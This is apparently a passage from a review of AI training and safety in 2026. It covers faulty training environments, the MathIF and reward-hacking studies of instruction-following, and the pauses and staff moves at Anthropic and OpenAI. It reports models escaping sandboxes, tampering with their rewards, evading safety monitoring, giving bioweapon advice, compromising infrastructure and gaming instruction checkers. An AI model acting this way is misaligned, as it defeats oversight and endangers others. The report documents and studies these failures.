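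By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that several misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. Reviewers flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and Anthropic put them back only after repairing them. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

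To see what such flaws can cause, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its real environments. Models had already cheated in some of them during training, and reviewers had found ways to cheat in the rest. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to cause harm to get them. In simulations it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' infrastructure and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring so it could cheat.

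The behaviour had spread far beyond the ordinary training tasks on which the model had learned to cheat. As with the simulated Hugging Face attack, comparing the model with its version from before this training suggests that the training was the cause. However, the model had much more opportunity to cheat than in normal training, because it could do so in all 80 environments. The experiment can't show how much the flaws in ordinary training contributed to the real incidents of 2026, and Anthropic suspects only a partial connection.

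Anthropic found that adding training environments designed to teach aligned behaviour substantially reduced cheating and the pursuit of rewards. It also thinks its checks on environments are a major reason its released models are less dangerous, but it did not compare otherwise identical production runs with and without those checks.

Anthropic doesn't blame competition for the backlog, but competition does give a company a reason to add environments quickly, and checking them slows it down. Customers give the company some reason to check environments anyway, since nobody wants to pay for code that passes its tests without working. That reason is weaker when the cheating succeeds, because customers may never discover it.

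### Reasoning models that ignore instructions

Training can reduce control even when the scoring is correct, if the scoring leaves out something that users want. Developers train models to reason at length because this greatly improves their mathematics and programming. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models still follow simple instructions.

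The MathIF test has 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions. Each comes with one, two or three instructions that a program can check, such as to avoid commas, answer in Chinese or finish with a fixed phrase. Under the strict score, a model that follows two instructions out of three scores zero for that problem. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on only 50.7% of the problems. Larger models were not reliably better. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 44.1%, the 8-billion-parameter version 37.9% and the 32-billion-parameter version 43.8%.

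Fu and colleagues also trained four small Qwen2.5 models to reason, using several methods. The 7-billion-parameter general model changed the most:

| Training given to Qwen2.5-7B | Followed every instruction | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
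| Reinforcement learning only, with a small reward for format | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The model got better at mathematics but worse at obeying instructions, probably because the main reward depended only on the final answer. Adding a small format reward for separating the reasoning from the answer prevented most of the decline in obedience, but also reduced the gain in mathematics. The evidence from the other three models is weaker, since their obedience scores fell by only about two points or less, and one rose slightly with the format reward. All four models started with such low obedience scores that there was little room for them to fall.

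Longer reasoning seems to be part of the cause. When a model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The more often they did this, the fewer instructions the model followed on the same problems. They suspect that the model loses track of instructions when a lot of reasoning comes between them and the answer. Repeating the instructions at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's strict score from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its share of correct answers from 70.0% to 63.8%. In a smaller model, the same change barely improved instruction-following and cut correct answers from 51.9% to 30.0%.

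Few answers would be both correct and obedient even if the two goals were unrelated, so the small share of such answers, which the researchers also cite, doesn't show that the goals conflict. DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama followed every instruction 22% of the time and solved 36% of the problems. If the two were unrelated, about 8% of its answers would be both correct and obedient, 28% correct only and 14% obedient only, which is the pattern the researchers describe. The training experiments and the fall in correct answers when instructions are repeated are better evidence of a conflict.

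MathIF scores for the leading models of 2026 do not appear to be public. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested a related problem, whether open models follow instructions about the reasoning itself, such as its language or length. The best model complied in fewer than 25% of cases. For a developer who wants to read or limit a model's reasoning, this failure is more serious than a punctuation error.

Developers can also directly reward models for following instructions. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which rewards for checkable instructions improved instruction-following. The loss that Fu and colleagues found is therefore not an inevitable result of reasoning. But these rewards can be incomplete too. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that some published models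 followed more instructions after this kind of training but gave worse answers. Even frontier models could get full marks for answers with almost no content. For example, a model asked for three bullet points without commas could satisfy the checker with three useless ones.

Yoon and colleagues added a second reward, calculated from probabilities, to preserve answer quality. In models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this improved obedience and kept quality near or above its starting level. On three other tests of instruction-following, the trained models beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons.

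### Who decides when to slow down

Better rewards, checks and tests take time and staff that a company could use for its next product. Several decisions in 2026 suggest what makes companies spend more or less on this work.

In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It weakened that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the revised scaling policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause for lack of safeguards if it has no significant lead over a competitor. The company now also publishes goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The revision is the most direct evidence here that competition can lower the safety standards a company will promise, although a company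 can still do more than it has promised.

Two months later, before the incidents of July, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic had decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's defences weren't keeping up. The transfer was temporary, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. The transfer shows how a product business can help safety, since the company already employed these engineers to build products. But most of their work protected Anthropic's systems and did not change how its models behave.

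The summer's pauses followed incidents. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Some other research continued, and the company released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

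Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and stopped outside security tests of unreleased models. By the end of August the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may be wrong.

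OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models and sent teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI also said it had fixed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood had found in its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

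OpenAI says it will slow down or stop when continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. In both pauses, the company itself decided what was unacceptable and when the risk had passed. The pauses show that it will accept some delay after a serious failure, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop for a risk that had not yet caused an incident.

Anthropic's latest delay is better evidence on that point. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would begin pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. According to Barkha Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), he said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects will continue, and the company may extend the delay if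 it isn't satisfied by January.

Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Anthropic could afford to wait more easily than most companies. Its share listing on 19 November had raised \$81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026), though nothing suggests that the listing caused the delay.

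In September, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could lead to a race to the bottom. He now says voluntary commitments are not enough and wants legally enforceable standards. One of his proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The difference may reflect how long a company believes it can wait while its competitors are free to continue, although the 14-day wait is also an experiment.

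None of these companies has published a measurement of how much a pause improved its models' behaviour, so the decisions are evidence of effort but not of its results.

### Safety's share of the work

The staff transfers show that effort increased, but not how large it was before. No reliable figure for safety's share of AI research appears to be public. Anthropic's figures for the staff it moved exclude people who were already doing such work, and they combine alignment with security and other tasks.

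OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% as much computation as the models themselves, according to the Russian magazine Profile's report on the August pause (2026). Monitoring therefore accounts for about one-sixth of the combined total. The estimate covers running one safeguard and does not include safety research.

Any estimate would also depend on what counts as safety research. Anthropic divides its research into three categories. Capabilities work makes models better at tasks in general, "alignment capabilities" work develops training methods such as RLHF, and "alignment science" tests whether those methods succeed. Suppose a company spent 60% of its research budget on capabilities, 25% on alignment capabilities and 15% on alignment science. Someone who regards RLHF as product development would put safety's share at 15%, while someone who counts it as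 safety research, as Anthropic does, would put it at 40%.
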